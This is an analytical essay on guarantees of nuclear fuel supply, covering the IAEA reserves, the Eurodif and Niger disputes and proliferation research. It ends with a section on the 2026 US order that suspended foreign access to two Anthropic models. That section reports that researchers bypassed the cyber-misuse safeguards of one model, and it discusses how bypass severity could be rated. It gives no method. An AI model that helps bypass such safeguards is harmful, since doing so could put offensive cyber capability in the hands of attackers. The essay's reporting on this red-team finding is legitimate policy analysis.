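The LEU Bank's draft rules of May 2009 covered disruptions that were "not related to technical or commercial considerations", and the Director General was to assess the nature of each disruption. Goldschmidt doubted that the Director General could do this. He wrote that the IAEA does not know the terms of fuel contracts and is not competent to rule on whether either side has kept them. Contracts typically reserve that judgement for a three-member arbitral tribunal, which can take months or even years. Goldschmidt also asked how the Director General would confirm that a country had been unable to buy LEU elsewhere.

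Suppose an enrichment company in country A stops shipping to country B and blames late payment. B says it withheld payment because A's government had already decided to refuse the export licence. Whether the disruption is commercial or political depends on who defaulted first, and a tribunal might need two years to find out, while B's next reactor reload is due in September.

The IAEA's final criteria partly resolve this objection because they do not mention commercial reasons or breach of contract. On a plain reading, the Director General has to establish that the fuel is not arriving and that nobody else will supply it, without deciding who is at fault. But Amano described the test as one for "non-commercial" disruptions, which suggests that the IAEA still expects to turn away a customer that simply has not paid.

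The Angarsk criteria still exclude commercial disputes, but their standard of proof is low enough that the IAEA does not have to rule on the cause when nobody contradicts the customer. If the enrichment company submits unpaid invoices, the Director General must decide whether the dispute is commercial, which Goldschmidt said he could not do.

Goldschmidt was right about the IAEA's competence, but releasing fuel does not have to settle the contract dispute. B pays for the LEU, inspectors keep track of it, and a tribunal can still decide later whether B or the company owes damages. A low standard of proof is justified because a reactor may stand idle if the Director General wrongly refuses a request, whereas a wrong approval only shrinks the reserve until somebody refills it.

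His doubt about the market test is harder to answer, because B would have to prove that every other seller had refused. The published criteria also provide no appeal if the Director General turns B down. The Statute puts the Director General under the Board's control, so B could complain to the Board, but A might be a member.

Arbitration has a further weakness when a government stops a shipment for political reasons. The tribunal judges the company that sold the fuel, not its government, and commercial contracts commonly excuse a seller whose government forbids the sale. The buyer could therefore wait two years for a ruling that nobody had broken the contract.

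### Iran's stake in Eurodif

Eurodif was an enrichment company in which several countries paid for a plant in France and had the right to buy its output. In 1974 France and the Shah's government in Iran agreed to cooperate on nuclear energy. Under contracts signed on 23 February 1975, Iran agreed to lend $1 billion to the French Atomic Energy Commission, and the French state guaranteed repayment. These details come from *Iran (Islamic Republic of) and Others v Société Eurodif* (1989), a judgment of the Court of Cassation, France's highest civil court.

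Iran also owned part of Eurodif through a holding company, Sofidif. Barzashka's *Iran Owned Part of Eurodif*, citing a 1977 study for the US government, reports that Sofidif held 25 per cent of Eurodif and Iran held 40 per cent of Sofidif. Iran's indirect share was therefore 10 per cent, which entitled it to 10 per cent of the enriched uranium. The plant's capacity was about 8 million SWU a year, according to the Arms Control Association's *Iran and Foreign Enrichment*, so Iran's share could have refuelled about seven large reactors a year. In 1977 Iran paid another $180 million in advance for enrichment.

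The French and Iranian accounts of the breakdown begin at different points. In the French account, which the courts accepted, Iran broke off first. Early in 1979, after the revolution, it stopped telling Eurodif how much enrichment it needed and suspended its payments. In June the new government gave notice that it was abandoning the nuclear programme and would take no more enriched uranium. Eurodif had just built a plant, partly to serve Iran, which began operating that year. Eurodif and Sofidif treated the notice as a sudden repudiation of the contracts and claimed compensation.

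Iran's account focuses on events about a decade later, when it wanted nuclear power again and demanded enriched uranium under the old contract. France replied that the contract had expired in 1990. Iran was by then under Western sanctions. It had lent the money for the plant, still owned its indirect share, and never received any fuel. Iranian officials have since cited the refusal as proof that foreign suppliers are unreliable.

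Both accounts can be accurate, because they describe different decisions. The Arms Control Association presents Eurodif as a troubled model for multinational plants, but it also says that Iran cancelled first. The legal question is whether Iran's 1979 cancellation ended only its purchases or also its right to uranium as a shareholder. The Court of Cassation described that right as corresponding to Iran's share of the capital, which supports Iran's position. France answered that deliveries depended on a supply contract with an end date. If France was right, Iran had no remaining claim when France refused to supply it, but if Iran was right, it lost its supply while it still owned part of the plant.

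### The frozen loan

Eurodif and Sofidif began arbitration under the rules of the International Chamber of Commerce, as their agreements provided. To make sure there would be money to collect, they also asked the president of the Paris commercial court to freeze the sums France owed Iran on the loan. The judge provisionally froze 9 billion francs.

The French Atomic Energy Commission owed Iran the loan, but also held most of the capital of Sofidif, which wanted the repayment blocked. Iran had reason to doubt that a French court would be neutral, though the judges did not always side with the French companies.

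The deciding issue was state immunity, the rule that creditors cannot normally seize a foreign government's assets. French law allowed an exception for assets that the state had committed to the commercial activity behind the claim. In April 1982 the Paris Court of Appeal lifted the freeze, reasoning that the money, once repaid, would be ordinary public funds with no fixed purpose. The Court of Cassation overturned that ruling in March 1984, because the debt came from money lent for the nuclear programme, and sent the case to the appeal court at Versailles. The Versailles court upheld the freeze in July 1986, and the Court of Cassation rejected Iran's final appeal in March 1989.

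Iran had also argued that a national court should not examine a dispute already before arbitrators. The judges replied that a temporary freeze required only prima facie evidence of a debt, and left the merits to the arbitrators. The Director General applies the same standard to requests for fuel from Angarsk. The standard that helped a supplier obtain security for its claim in Paris would there help a customer that needed uranium.

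While the courts considered the freeze, the two governments negotiated. In late 1986 they agreed to send the loan dispute to international arbitration, and France was to repay $330 million of the loan. Iran's parliament ratified the agreement on 17 May 1987, according to the energy newsletter MEES (*Majlis Approves Arbitration for Eurodif Dispute*, 1987).

The dispute ended in a settlement at the end of 1991, twelve years after Iran's cancellation. Iran received a total of $1.6 billion for the loan and interest. American consumer prices were by then about two and a half times their 1975 level, so the money bought less than the original loan would have in 1975. The French companies also received compensation, partly from an export insurer. Iran kept its indirect share in Eurodif but got no uranium.

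The length of the proceedings affected what Iran could win. France held that the supply contract expired in 1990, while the dispute was still going on. Even if Iran had then won on every point, France could have argued that it owed only money. Each year of litigation weakens a customer's claim to deliveries, because less of the contract term remains.

Eurodif operated under French law alone. Urenco rests on an international agreement between Britain, Germany and the Netherlands, so no single government can set its rules. The Angarsk enrichment centre also has an intergovernmental agreement, but the company operates under Russian law and the agreement names no outside judge.

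### Orano's uranium in Niger

A dispute in Niger reversed the usual positions, since the host government was withholding uranium from Orano, the foreign company that mined it. Orano owns 63.4 per cent of Somaïr, which operates a mine at Arlit, and a Nigerien state company owns the rest. After the 2023 military coup, Somaïr could not resume uranium sales because the authorities did not approve an export route. Niger took operational control of the mine in December 2024 and announced in 2025 that it would nationalise Somaïr.

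Orano brought several arbitration cases. On 23 September 2025, a tribunal at the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, which hears foreign investors' claims against states, ordered Niger not to sell or transfer the withheld uranium to third parties. It also asked Niger to release Orano's representative, whom the authorities had held since May, according to World Nuclear News' *Tribunal decision supports Orano in Somaïr dispute* (2025). The article relies on Orano's account of the decision.

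The order came about nine months after Niger took control of the mine, far sooner than anything Iran obtained. It required Niger to leave the uranium unsold, which protected Orano's claim but released no uranium to Orano and did nothing for a power station waiting for fuel. The tribunal has no officials at the mine or the border, so it relied on the government that had taken the uranium to obey even this limited order.

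The procedure is also open only to investors. Orano could use it because it owned most of the mine. A utility that had ordered uranium from Somaïr would have had a contract claim against the seller, but probably no claim against Niger.

### Money, freezes and deliveries

| Forum | Case or scheme | Time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consultation or negotiation under a scheme | Angarsk reserve, enrichment centre, British assurance | No deadline | No publicly known ruling |
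| Tribunal under the host agreement | LEU Bank | Up to a year to appoint | No publicly known case |
| French courts | Eurodif | 1979 to 1989 | Iran's loan repayments frozen |
| Commercial arbitration, then settlement | Eurodif | 1979 to 1991 | Iran repaid $1.6 billion; no uranium |
| Investment tribunal | Orano and Niger | Nine months after Niger took the mine | Niger ordered not to sell; no uranium released |
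| Bargaining between governments | Tarapur, 1980–82 | About two years | France supplied the fuel |
| Bargaining between governments | Canada, Europe and Japan, 1977 | About one year | Canada resumed deliveries |

No party in these cases obtained the uranium it claimed through a court or tribunal. Supply resumed only when governments reached a deal. India argued that the United States had broken the 1963 agreement, but it accepted French fuel without going to court. Canada resumed uranium exports to Europe and Japan once they agreed to stricter terms, although they had kept to the old ones.

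Bargaining was faster than litigation, but its outcome depended on who could hold out longer, and a customer with no fuel in reserve had little time to insist on its rights. A tribunal might give more weight to the original promise, but its ruling would come too late to keep the reactor running.

Two litigated disputes are too few to show that tribunals never restore supply. Companies usually keep commercial arbitration confidential, so a disagreement over a late shipment that was resolved within weeks, with the fuel on its way, would probably leave no public record. The Eurodif dispute became known because it involved a revolution, frozen state funds and a large French public debt. The evidence that tribunals do not restore supply is stronger for disputes in which a government has decided to stop the trade, since a ruling against a company does not give it an export licence.

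Money is an adequate remedy when the customer can buy elsewhere. If a customer pays $75 million for a fuel reload that never comes and buys another for $90 million, a tribunal can award it the refund and the extra $15 million. If no one else will sell, the customer's loss is the $1 billion cost of an idle reactor, and many commercial contracts limit claims for such losses.

The French courts froze Iran's money before the arbitrators had decided the case, because otherwise the companies might have won an award they could not collect. A fuel customer could make the same argument and ask a judge to keep deliveries going until its case was over. None of the scheme agreements expressly gives a judge that power. The closest substitute is the Director General's authority to release LEU from a reserve, which does not require the original supplier to deliver.

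## Whether fuel guarantees changed decisions to enrich uranium

Suppliers offered guaranteed fuel so that fewer countries would build enrichment plants. No published study appears to have measured whether the guarantees worked. Political scientists have done many statistical studies of the spread of nuclear weapons, but much of their data ends in 2000, ten years before the Angarsk reserve opened. They also mostly ask which states sought a bomb, not which chose to enrich uranium. Japan and the Netherlands, for example, enrich uranium but have never had a weapons programme. The studies are still useful because they show how governments behave when they depend on foreign nuclear supplies.

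### Civil nuclear supply and the bomb

Fuhrmann's *Spreading Temptation* (2009) analysed more than 2,000 bilateral civil nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Countries that received help were more likely to start a weapons programme and to complete one, especially if they faced security threats. This was true even of ordinary help, such as training scientists or supplying a power reactor. Kroenig's *Exporting the Bomb* (2010) found a similar link for much more dangerous exports, namely enrichment and reprocessing technology and bomb designs.

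These results are limited evidence against fuel guarantees, even though guarantees make it more attractive to own a reactor. Many of the agreements in Fuhrmann's data covered technology and training, whereas a country doesn't learn how to enrich uranium by receiving LEU. Signing an agreement is also a loose measure of having a nuclear industry. Miller (2017) points out in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* that more than 20 countries in the data signed agreements on nuclear power and never began building a reactor.

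For each country and each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller recorded whether the country had a power reactor and whether it started a weapons programme the following year. Countries with a reactor running or under construction did so in 0.51 per cent of years (four starts in 780 country-years), against 0.20 per cent for the others (eleven in 5,418). The difference rests on few starts, and it reverses if only operating reactors count, with 0.17 per cent for countries that had them and 0.25 per cent for those that did not.

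Industrialised countries are both more likely to build reactors and better able to build bombs, so Miller ran nine regression models, most of which adjusted for wealth, industry or political circumstances. Seven gave a negative estimate for reactors, and none of the nine estimates was statistically distinguishable from zero. One of the positive estimates implied that a reactor programme raises the odds of seeking a weapon by 40 per cent. In the same model, industrial capacity multiplied the odds by seven. Miller acknowledges that his tests have limited statistical power, and with so few cases the data cannot exclude a moderate effect in either direction.

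Miller's explanation for the weak link matters more for fuel guarantees than the estimates do. He argues that a reactor programme draws the attention of inspectors and intelligence agencies and makes a country dependent on fuel that others can withhold. When he wrote, 31 countries ran nuclear power plants but only 12 made fuel rods for the most common type of reactor. Among states pursuing nuclear weapons, those with a reactor programme faced American sanctions in 29 per cent of years, compared with 8.9 per cent for those without one.

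### Leverage that a guarantee could weaken

In 1977 Taiwanese officials met to discuss American demands about their nuclear programme. Taiwan imported more than 80 per cent of its energy and expected nuclear plants to produce half of its electricity soon. Most of them said Taiwan had to accept the demands because the United States controlled its fuel. The United States also threatened to cut off South Korea's nuclear supplies, and Canada threatened to withhold reactors. Taiwan and South Korea both gave up their weapons programmes in the late 1970s. Miller adds that the United States threatened both countries' security ties and foreign aid, and that friendly states like these were the most likely to give way.

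Sweden came to depend on American enriched uranium almost by accident. It had planned its reactors partly as a source of plutonium for weapons. By 1963 its nuclear officials had concluded that reactors running on enriched uranium made more financial sense, and the United States was keeping the price of that fuel low. Using American fuel meant accepting American inspections, which made a Swedish bomb harder to build.

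Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, tested the effect of the threat of sanctions using a worldwide sample from 1950 to 2000. Since the late 1970s, when Congress wrote sanctions into law, they have failed to stop weapons programmes already under way but have deterred states that depended on the United States from starting one. Only states with little to lose went ahead and were punished, so sanctions look less effective than they are. According to Brown University's profile *Nicholas Miller*, nearly a dozen countries started weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have since.

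Other changes came within the same few years, so their effects are hard to separate. In a review forum published by H-Diplo/ISSF, a network of international history scholars, one critic objected that Miller neglects the Soviet Union, which worked with the United States to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Another pointed to the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which began restricting exports in the mid-1970s.

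If Miller is even partly right, an unconditional fuel guarantee would have weakened the argument that persuaded the Taiwanese officials, a drawback that promoters of guarantees seldom mentioned. The existing reserves mostly avoid this by excluding any country with a safeguards issue before the IAEA's Board. But suppose country A stops selling fuel to country B because its spies have found signs of a weapons programme, and A can't reveal the evidence. The Board then has no safeguards issue to consider, so B can still apply to the LEU Bank if other sellers also refuse.

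Suppliers can also use nuclear assistance as a reward. In the years after India's 1974 test, most suppliers made joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty and related agreements a condition of assistance. Gibbons (2019), in *Supply to Deny*, used case studies of government decisions to show that this assistance helped persuade states to join. The reward was nuclear technology rather than emergency fuel, as in the Emirates' bargain with the United States.

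### When distrust led to enrichment

The best historical evidence that a guarantee could matter comes from the 1970s, when buyers lost confidence in the United States as a supplier. In a 1979 MIT study, Thomas Neff and Henry Jacoby concluded that doubts about American supply had sped up commitments to national enrichment and reprocessing plants, particularly in Western Europe (quoted in Arms Control Wonk, 2008, a blog on nuclear policy). Urenco and Eurodif were taking shape there at the time. But France and its partners had formed Eurodif in 1973, a year before the United States stopped signing new enrichment contracts, so the American decision hastened plans that already existed.

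In November 1983 Argentina's government revealed that it had secretly built an enrichment plant at Pilcaniyeu. It said it could no longer rely on the United States, which had stopped supplying enriched uranium after passing its 1978 export law. Scholars still disagree about whether Argentina's military rulers also wanted the option of building weapons. A fuel guarantee would have removed the government's stated reason for enriching uranium, but not any interest in weapons.

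*What Determines the Extent of National Reliance on Civil Nuclear Power?* (Nelson and Sprecher, 2008) came closest to studying fuel assurances statistically. Nelson and Sprecher tested 14 possible explanations for the share of a state's electricity that comes from nuclear power. Their final model kept five of them and explained 53 per cent of the variation. An earlier version covered 86 states, according to NSSPI's *Motivating Factors of States Seeking to Acquire Civil Nuclear Programs*. They used the model to examine the premise of fuel assurances and why so few states had been willing to give up sensitive technology in return. Such a model can identify factors associated with heavy use of nuclear power, but it can't show how a fuel reserve changes a government's decisions, and no reserve existed in 2008 for governments to consider.

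### National choices since 2010

No country that lacked an enrichment plant in 2010 is publicly known to have opened one since, apart from North Korea, which showed a new centrifuge plant to American visitors that November. This is weak evidence that the fuel reserves worked, because most countries with reactors had never enriched uranium. A plant serving only a few reactors is rarely economical. The choices of states that seriously considered enrichment are more informative.

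| State | Choice since 2010 | Stated or likely reasons |
|---|---|---|
| Iran | Kept enriching and raised the level to 60 per cent in 2021 | Distrust of suppliers, prestige, probably a weapons option |
| Brazil | Kept and expanded its plant at Resende | Fuel independence, technology also used in its submarine programme |
| Argentina | Revived the Pilcaniyeu plant | Recovering a national capability |
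| Saudi Arabia | Has not renounced enrichment; in January 2025 its energy minister said it would enrich uranium and sell it | Export revenue, rivalry with Iran |
| South Korea | Won American support in November 2025 for a process leading to civil enrichment | Fuel security |
| Taiwan | Promised the United States in 2014 not to enrich | Terms of continued American nuclear cooperation |
| Vietnam | Stated a non-binding intention in 2014 to rely on the world market | Terms of American nuclear cooperation |

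No government in the table is publicly known to have cited a fuel reserve as a reason for its choice. Taiwan and Vietnam made their commitments in agreements that gave them access to American technology, and the Vietnamese text refers to the existing international market. The Emirates announced its policy in 2008, before any of the reserves opened, although the prospect of one may have made the decision easier.

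A fuel guarantee does not address Saudi Arabia's wish to sell enriched uranium, or the view, which Argentina and Brazil have held, that enrichment is a mark of technical standing. South Korea should have been easier to reassure, because it has a clean record with inspectors today, buys from several suppliers, and by 2009 already held enough fuel and enriched uranium to run its reactors for a year. But its interest in enrichment grew after 2022, when Russia's invasion of Ukraine made Russian supplies less dependable. The LEU Bank could refuel only three of South Korea's more than two dozen reactors.

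### Offers of fuel to Iran

Governments have offered Iran outside fuel many times, on varying terms. In June 2006 the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and Germany proposed legally binding supply guarantees, a share in an enrichment plant in Russia, and a stock of up to five years' fuel for Iran alone. The offer was far more generous to a single customer than any of the reserves that followed. It required Iran to first suspend enrichment, which it had begun only that spring, and Iran refused.

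Russia meanwhile fuelled the Bushehr power plant on condition that Iran return the spent fuel. Early in 2007 Russia held back the first load, blaming late payments, while press reports linked the delay to Iran's refusal to stop enriching. Deliveries began that December, and Russia has supplied the plant ever since. Reliable deliveries to one reactor did not stop Iran from enriching, and the 2007 delay gave it another reason to doubt Russia.

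The October 2009 offer was to supply fuel for a research reactor in Tehran that makes medical isotopes and runs on uranium enriched to just under 20 per cent. Iran would send abroad about 1,200 kilograms of its own low-enriched uranium, most of its stock at the time. Russia would enrich it further, France would make it into fuel, and the reactor would receive the fuel about a year later.

Perkovich and Goldschmidt (2009), in *Establishing the Right Precedent in Supplying Fuel to Iran*, saw a chance to set a precedent for regularly sending all low-enriched uranium produced in Iran abroad to be made into fuel. In return, the Security Council might later accept low-level enrichment in Iran under strict safeguards. They wanted Iran to bring the Additional Protocol into force and accept permanent safeguards that would continue even if it left the Non-Proliferation Treaty. They also warned that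 by helping Iran run a reactor on 19.75 per cent enriched fuel, other governments could strengthen its claim that nobody should stop it from enriching to that level itself.

Iran accepted the swap in principle, then asked for the uranium and the finished fuel to be exchanged at the same time, inside Iran. Iranian officials could cite Eurodif as a reason not to give up their uranium in return for a promise of fuel. The other governments refused the exchange on those terms because they wanted the uranium out of the country first. In February 2010 Iran began enriching to nearly 20 per cent, saying that it needed the fuel. That May, Brazil and Turkey persuaded it to deposit 1,200 kilograms of LEU in Turkey. By then Iran had made much more LEU and intended to continue the higher enrichment, so the United States and its allies rejected the deal.

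The 2015 nuclear agreement limited Iran's enrichment without requiring Iran to end it. The United States left in 2018, and Iran then exceeded the limits one after another.

In the spring of 2025 American and Iranian negotiators discussed a regional consortium that would enrich uranium for Iran and its neighbours. Iran was willing to bring in partners but insisted on enriching on its own soil, and the United States wanted enrichment there to end. The location determines who can interrupt supply, because the host of a plant can seize it and partners abroad can lose access, as Ukraine did at Angarsk. In early June Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, rejected the American proposal. He argued that without enrichment even a hundred power plants would leave Iran dependent on the United States for fuel. Israel attacked Iran nine days later, and American aircraft then bombed its enrichment plants.

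The National Academies' *International Nuclear Fuel Cycle Centers*, a chapter of a joint 2009 study by American and Russian scientists, predicted that credible guarantees would help by focusing attention on the motives of countries that refused them. Iran's case shows how hard it is to infer motives from a refusal. Its refusals are what one would expect from a state that wanted a weapons option, but also from a state with Iran's experience of Eurodif. The governments making the offers were often the same ones imposing sanctions. A refusal is evidence about motives only if a country with purely civilian aims would have trusted the offer.

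### The case for relying on the market

The nuclear industry has long argued that buyers already have the security they need, and the National Academies' committees largely agreed. Mining, conversion, enrichment and fabrication each have a mature, competitive market, and reactor operators protect themselves with backup contracts and stocks. Fuel typically makes up less than a tenth of the cost of nuclear electricity, so an operator can afford some insurance. The committees thought interruptions for non-political reasons were unlikely and found little support for a guarantee against them.

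Ukraine's switch to Westinghouse and Urenco supports this view, since competitors replaced a hostile supplier without help from a reserve. But competition cannot help when governments act together. India could find almost no other source in 1980 because the few states able to sell enriched uranium were coordinating their export rules. Competition also produces new capacity slowly, so the American ban on Russian uranium needed years of waivers.

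Competition between suppliers can also make proliferation easier. Gheorghe (2019) argues in *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* that the spread of nuclear weapons depends on how strongly suppliers compete. If they form a cartel, fewer countries can acquire what a weapons programme needs. If great-power rivalry prevents a cartel, buyers can play sellers off against one another. Her argument covers all trade in nuclear technology and materials, but the fuel trade can be kept partly separate from the rest. The company that makes Urenco's centrifuges supplied them to plants in France and the United States as "black boxes", which French and American staff may not open. Several companies can therefore compete to sell enriched uranium while very few control the machines. This is probably the best arrangement for a supplier that wants to prevent proliferation, though it is also likely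 to frustrate buyers that want independence most.

The market argument is convincing for most customers. When many governments distrust a country, all sellers tend to refuse it at once, but the reserves usually exclude it too. The reserves therefore mainly help the rare state with a clean record that no seller will supply.

The National Academies' committees suggested making the offer more attractive. A country that promised not to enrich for 10 or 20 years could receive fuel after any interruption it had not caused by breaking its commitments, and perhaps even after an extreme price rise. Suppliers could also lease fuel and take it back after use. Transporting and storing spent fuel costs about a tenth as much as fresh fuel, and a government with nowhere to bury its waste might value this service more than access to a reserve. Neither idea is part of the existing reserves.

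### Seven years without a request

The LEU Bank has had no requests, as both its supporters and its sceptics would expect. Supporters can say that a supplier gains little from cutting off a country that can go to the bank, while sceptics can say that the market would have coped anyway.

Suppose, using invented figures, that without a bank there is a 2 per cent chance each year of a cut-off serious enough to qualify, and that a bank which deters suppliers halves this to 1 per cent. The chance of seven years without a request would then be 93 per cent if the bank deters suppliers and 87 per cent if it does not. The first chance is only about 1.07 times the second, and it would take more than 220 years without a request for that ratio to reach 10. Distrust of the procedure or inability to pay would explain a lack of requests just as well as deterrence.

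Better evidence would come from the discussions in which governments decide whether to build an enrichment plant. The account of Taiwan's 1977 meeting is valuable because it records what officials thought a fuel cut-off would do to Taiwan. No comparable account is public for the states that have considered enrichment since 2010. South Korea's debate should be the most informative, because its government has to explain publicly why it would spend money on a plant when it could keep buying fuel.

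## How access to frontier AI was given and withdrawn, 2025–2026

On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department ordered the American AI company Anthropic to stop giving foreign nationals access to its two newest models, released three days earlier. The department withdrew the order on 30 June, after private talks with the company. Foreign customers had no warning and no assurances like those that Britain and the IAEA offer for reactor fuel. The White House and the AI companies also restricted access on other occasions that year, usually less publicly.

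### Three days on the market

Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 share an underlying model but have different safeguards. Anthropic had announced an earlier version, Mythos Preview, in April. It kept that version from the public because it could quickly find and exploit security flaws in software, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic meet with House committee over advanced cyber models* (2026). Selected organisations could use it to find and repair flaws in their own systems, under a scheme called Project Glasswing. *Anthropic’s Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use* (Wingrove and Metz, 2026) reported that about 200 firms, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, had access by early June.

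On 9 June Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public. Less than three months earlier it had thought no existing safeguards were sufficient for such a model, as Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026). Automated filters now screened requests about hacking and sensitive biology, and passed the ones they blocked to an older model. Anthropic gave Mythos 5, which has fewer safeguards, only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

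The Commerce Department's letter arrived on Friday 12 June at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It covered access by foreign nationals anywhere in the world, including those living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick required a licence for such access "until further notice" and threatened criminal and civil penalties, according to Bloomberg's report in News Times (2026).

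The order took effect immediately. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time, so within hours it switched off both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available. Because American customers also lost access, both sides had a reason to settle quickly. If Anthropic had been able to sort users by nationality, the government could have cut off only foreigners, and fewer voters would have complained.

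### The security case and the objection

Lutnick gave no reason in the letter. Researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable 5's safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks, and the government had learned of their report. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) summarises the public case made by David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI adviser. Sacks said a partner trusted by both sides had demonstrated the bypass, and Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. He thought the bypass could make a working cyber weapon available, and presented the order as a reluctant last resort.

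Anthropic's own description supports part of this case. The company says Mythos 5 finds and exploits software flaws better than any other model and all but the most skilled people. Since Fable 5 contains the same model, only the safeguards kept those abilities from the public. A government that believed the safeguards had failed had good reason to act the same day rather than consult the public for months. It also had a reason to leave the details out of a letter that might leak, as this one did four days later.

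Anthropic disputed that the safeguards had failed. It said the technique exposed a few minor flaws that were already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. It later reported that several less capable models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, had identified the same flaws. It argued that perfect protection was probably impossible, so a government that recalled models over narrow weaknesses would stop nearly all new releases. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wanted a transparent process set out in law.

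Anthropic is an interested party, but outsiders can check its comparison because the other models are publicly available. The government's evidence is harder to check. Jeffrey Kessler, head of the Commerce Department's export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risk. He referred questions about the analysis to the department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, according to S&P Global (2026). But Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that the centre's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were extraordinarily strong. If so, it is hard to see what the centre found in June that warranted an emergency order.

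Some observers suspected that the June order reflected a grudge against Anthropic. The Defense Department had declared the company a supply-chain risk in March, after the two disagreed over limits on the military use of its models. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth celebrated the order, and the government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. But two weeks after the order, the government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6, which a quarrel with Anthropic does not explain.

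### From chips to access

Before June 2026, American export controls on AI applied mainly to chips. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which capped chip exports country by country and added the weights of advanced models to the control list. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it was rescinding the rule because it "stifled American innovation" (quoted in *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, Harvard Law Review). That July, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to promote export packages of American chips, models and software. The government was encouraging other countries to build on American AI less than a year before it cut off their access to two American models.

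For the June order the department used an "is-informed" letter, with which it notifies a single company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement applies immediately, with no public notice or comment. The department had used such letters before to block sales of advanced chips to China. Kessler told the House committee that they do not need sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary licence applications. An application from Anthropic to serve a customer in Canada would therefore have had wider government review than the worldwide ban did.

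*Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mayer Brown, sets out the letter's two legal grounds. One is a power to place interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might reach military intelligence services in countries of concern, such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown finds it plausible that such services would want these models. But it says that requiring a licence on these grounds for every foreign person, regardless of country, is unprecedented.

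It is also unclear whether using a hosted model counts as an export, since the user never receives the weights. The export control bureau advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export. In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which would hardly be necessary if the department already had this power.

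The best argument for the department is that access can pass on some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The Harvard Law Review essay replies that programmers can likewise reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the rules on releases to foreigners inside the United States exempt that version. Rozenshtein suggests that the government could instead treat certain dangerous answers as controlled technology. That would justify blocking those answers, but it would justify blocking all foreign access only if the filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did.

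A court might have settled the question. On 23 June Legion LegalTech, an American company that used Fable 5 and had employees in Canada, asked a federal court in Washington to strike down the order (The Next Web, 2026). It dropped the case once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The department therefore withdrew the order without having to defend its legal theory, which it can use again.

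### The terms of return

Access returned in stages. On 26 June Lutnick wrote to Anthropic again, citing "significant progress". The letter, which Tech Policy Press quotes, lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations listed in an annex, their foreign employees, and Anthropic's own foreign staff. The listed organisations were American and run or defend critical infrastructure. Fable 5, the model the public had been using, stayed blocked.

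The department lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. Foreign members of Project Glasswing went without Mythos 5 for longer than the order's 18 days, because Anthropic was still coordinating their access with the government when the order ended.

Neither side published the conditions for lifting the order. Anthropic trained a new filter that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also refused harmless programming requests more often. Lutnick described the result more broadly, writing on X that the talks had ensured Fable's "alignment" with American interests, according to Fortune (2026). Customers abroad could not tell from this whether the government had been worried about one weakness or something wider.

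Anthropic announced four commitments to the US government on 30 June, some of which continued existing work:

- designated agencies would get expanded early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, so that they could test both before a broad release
- the company would quickly notify the government of significant bypasses and patterns of misuse, and share its threat reports before publishing them
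- dedicated staff and a significant amount of computing power would support joint research and government testing
- it would work with the government and other companies towards a voluntary standard for security and evaluation

Anthropic made these commitments to the government, but its announcement mentions no promise from the government about notice, reasons or time limits for a future order, and no promise from either of them to customers abroad.

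Anthropic also proposed a scale for judging how serious a bypass is, which it was drafting with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The scale would consider how much the bypass adds to what attackers can do with existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much skill it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, the Amazon finding would score low on the first point because weaker models could do the same thing. If the government adopted such a scale, companies would have something like a defined revocation trigger, an event that allows a supplier to suspend supply. But the Commerce Department had not agreed to follow the scale the companies were drafting.

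### A voluntary review with classified criteria

Ten days before the letter, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). Under the order, officials are to develop classified tests of what AI models can do in cyberattack and defence. The director of the National Security Agency then decides which models are capable enough to count as "covered frontier models". Under a voluntary framework, developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to anyone else. They can also work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get it early.

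The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence for new models. It also gives no one a right they could enforce against the government, so a company or an ally could not sue under it.

The White House had already tried to influence who got early access. In the spring it opposed Anthropic's plan to share Mythos Preview with about 70 more organisations, citing national security and doubting whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve both its existing users and the government. The second concern, a shortage, is familiar to fuel suppliers. By early June about 200 firms had access, so the objection had at most a temporary effect.

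On 26 June, at the government's request, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners instead of launching it openly as planned. OpenAI said it had told the government which partners were taking part, while Wingrove and Metz reported that the government had approved them. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had cleared the company for a broad launch, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

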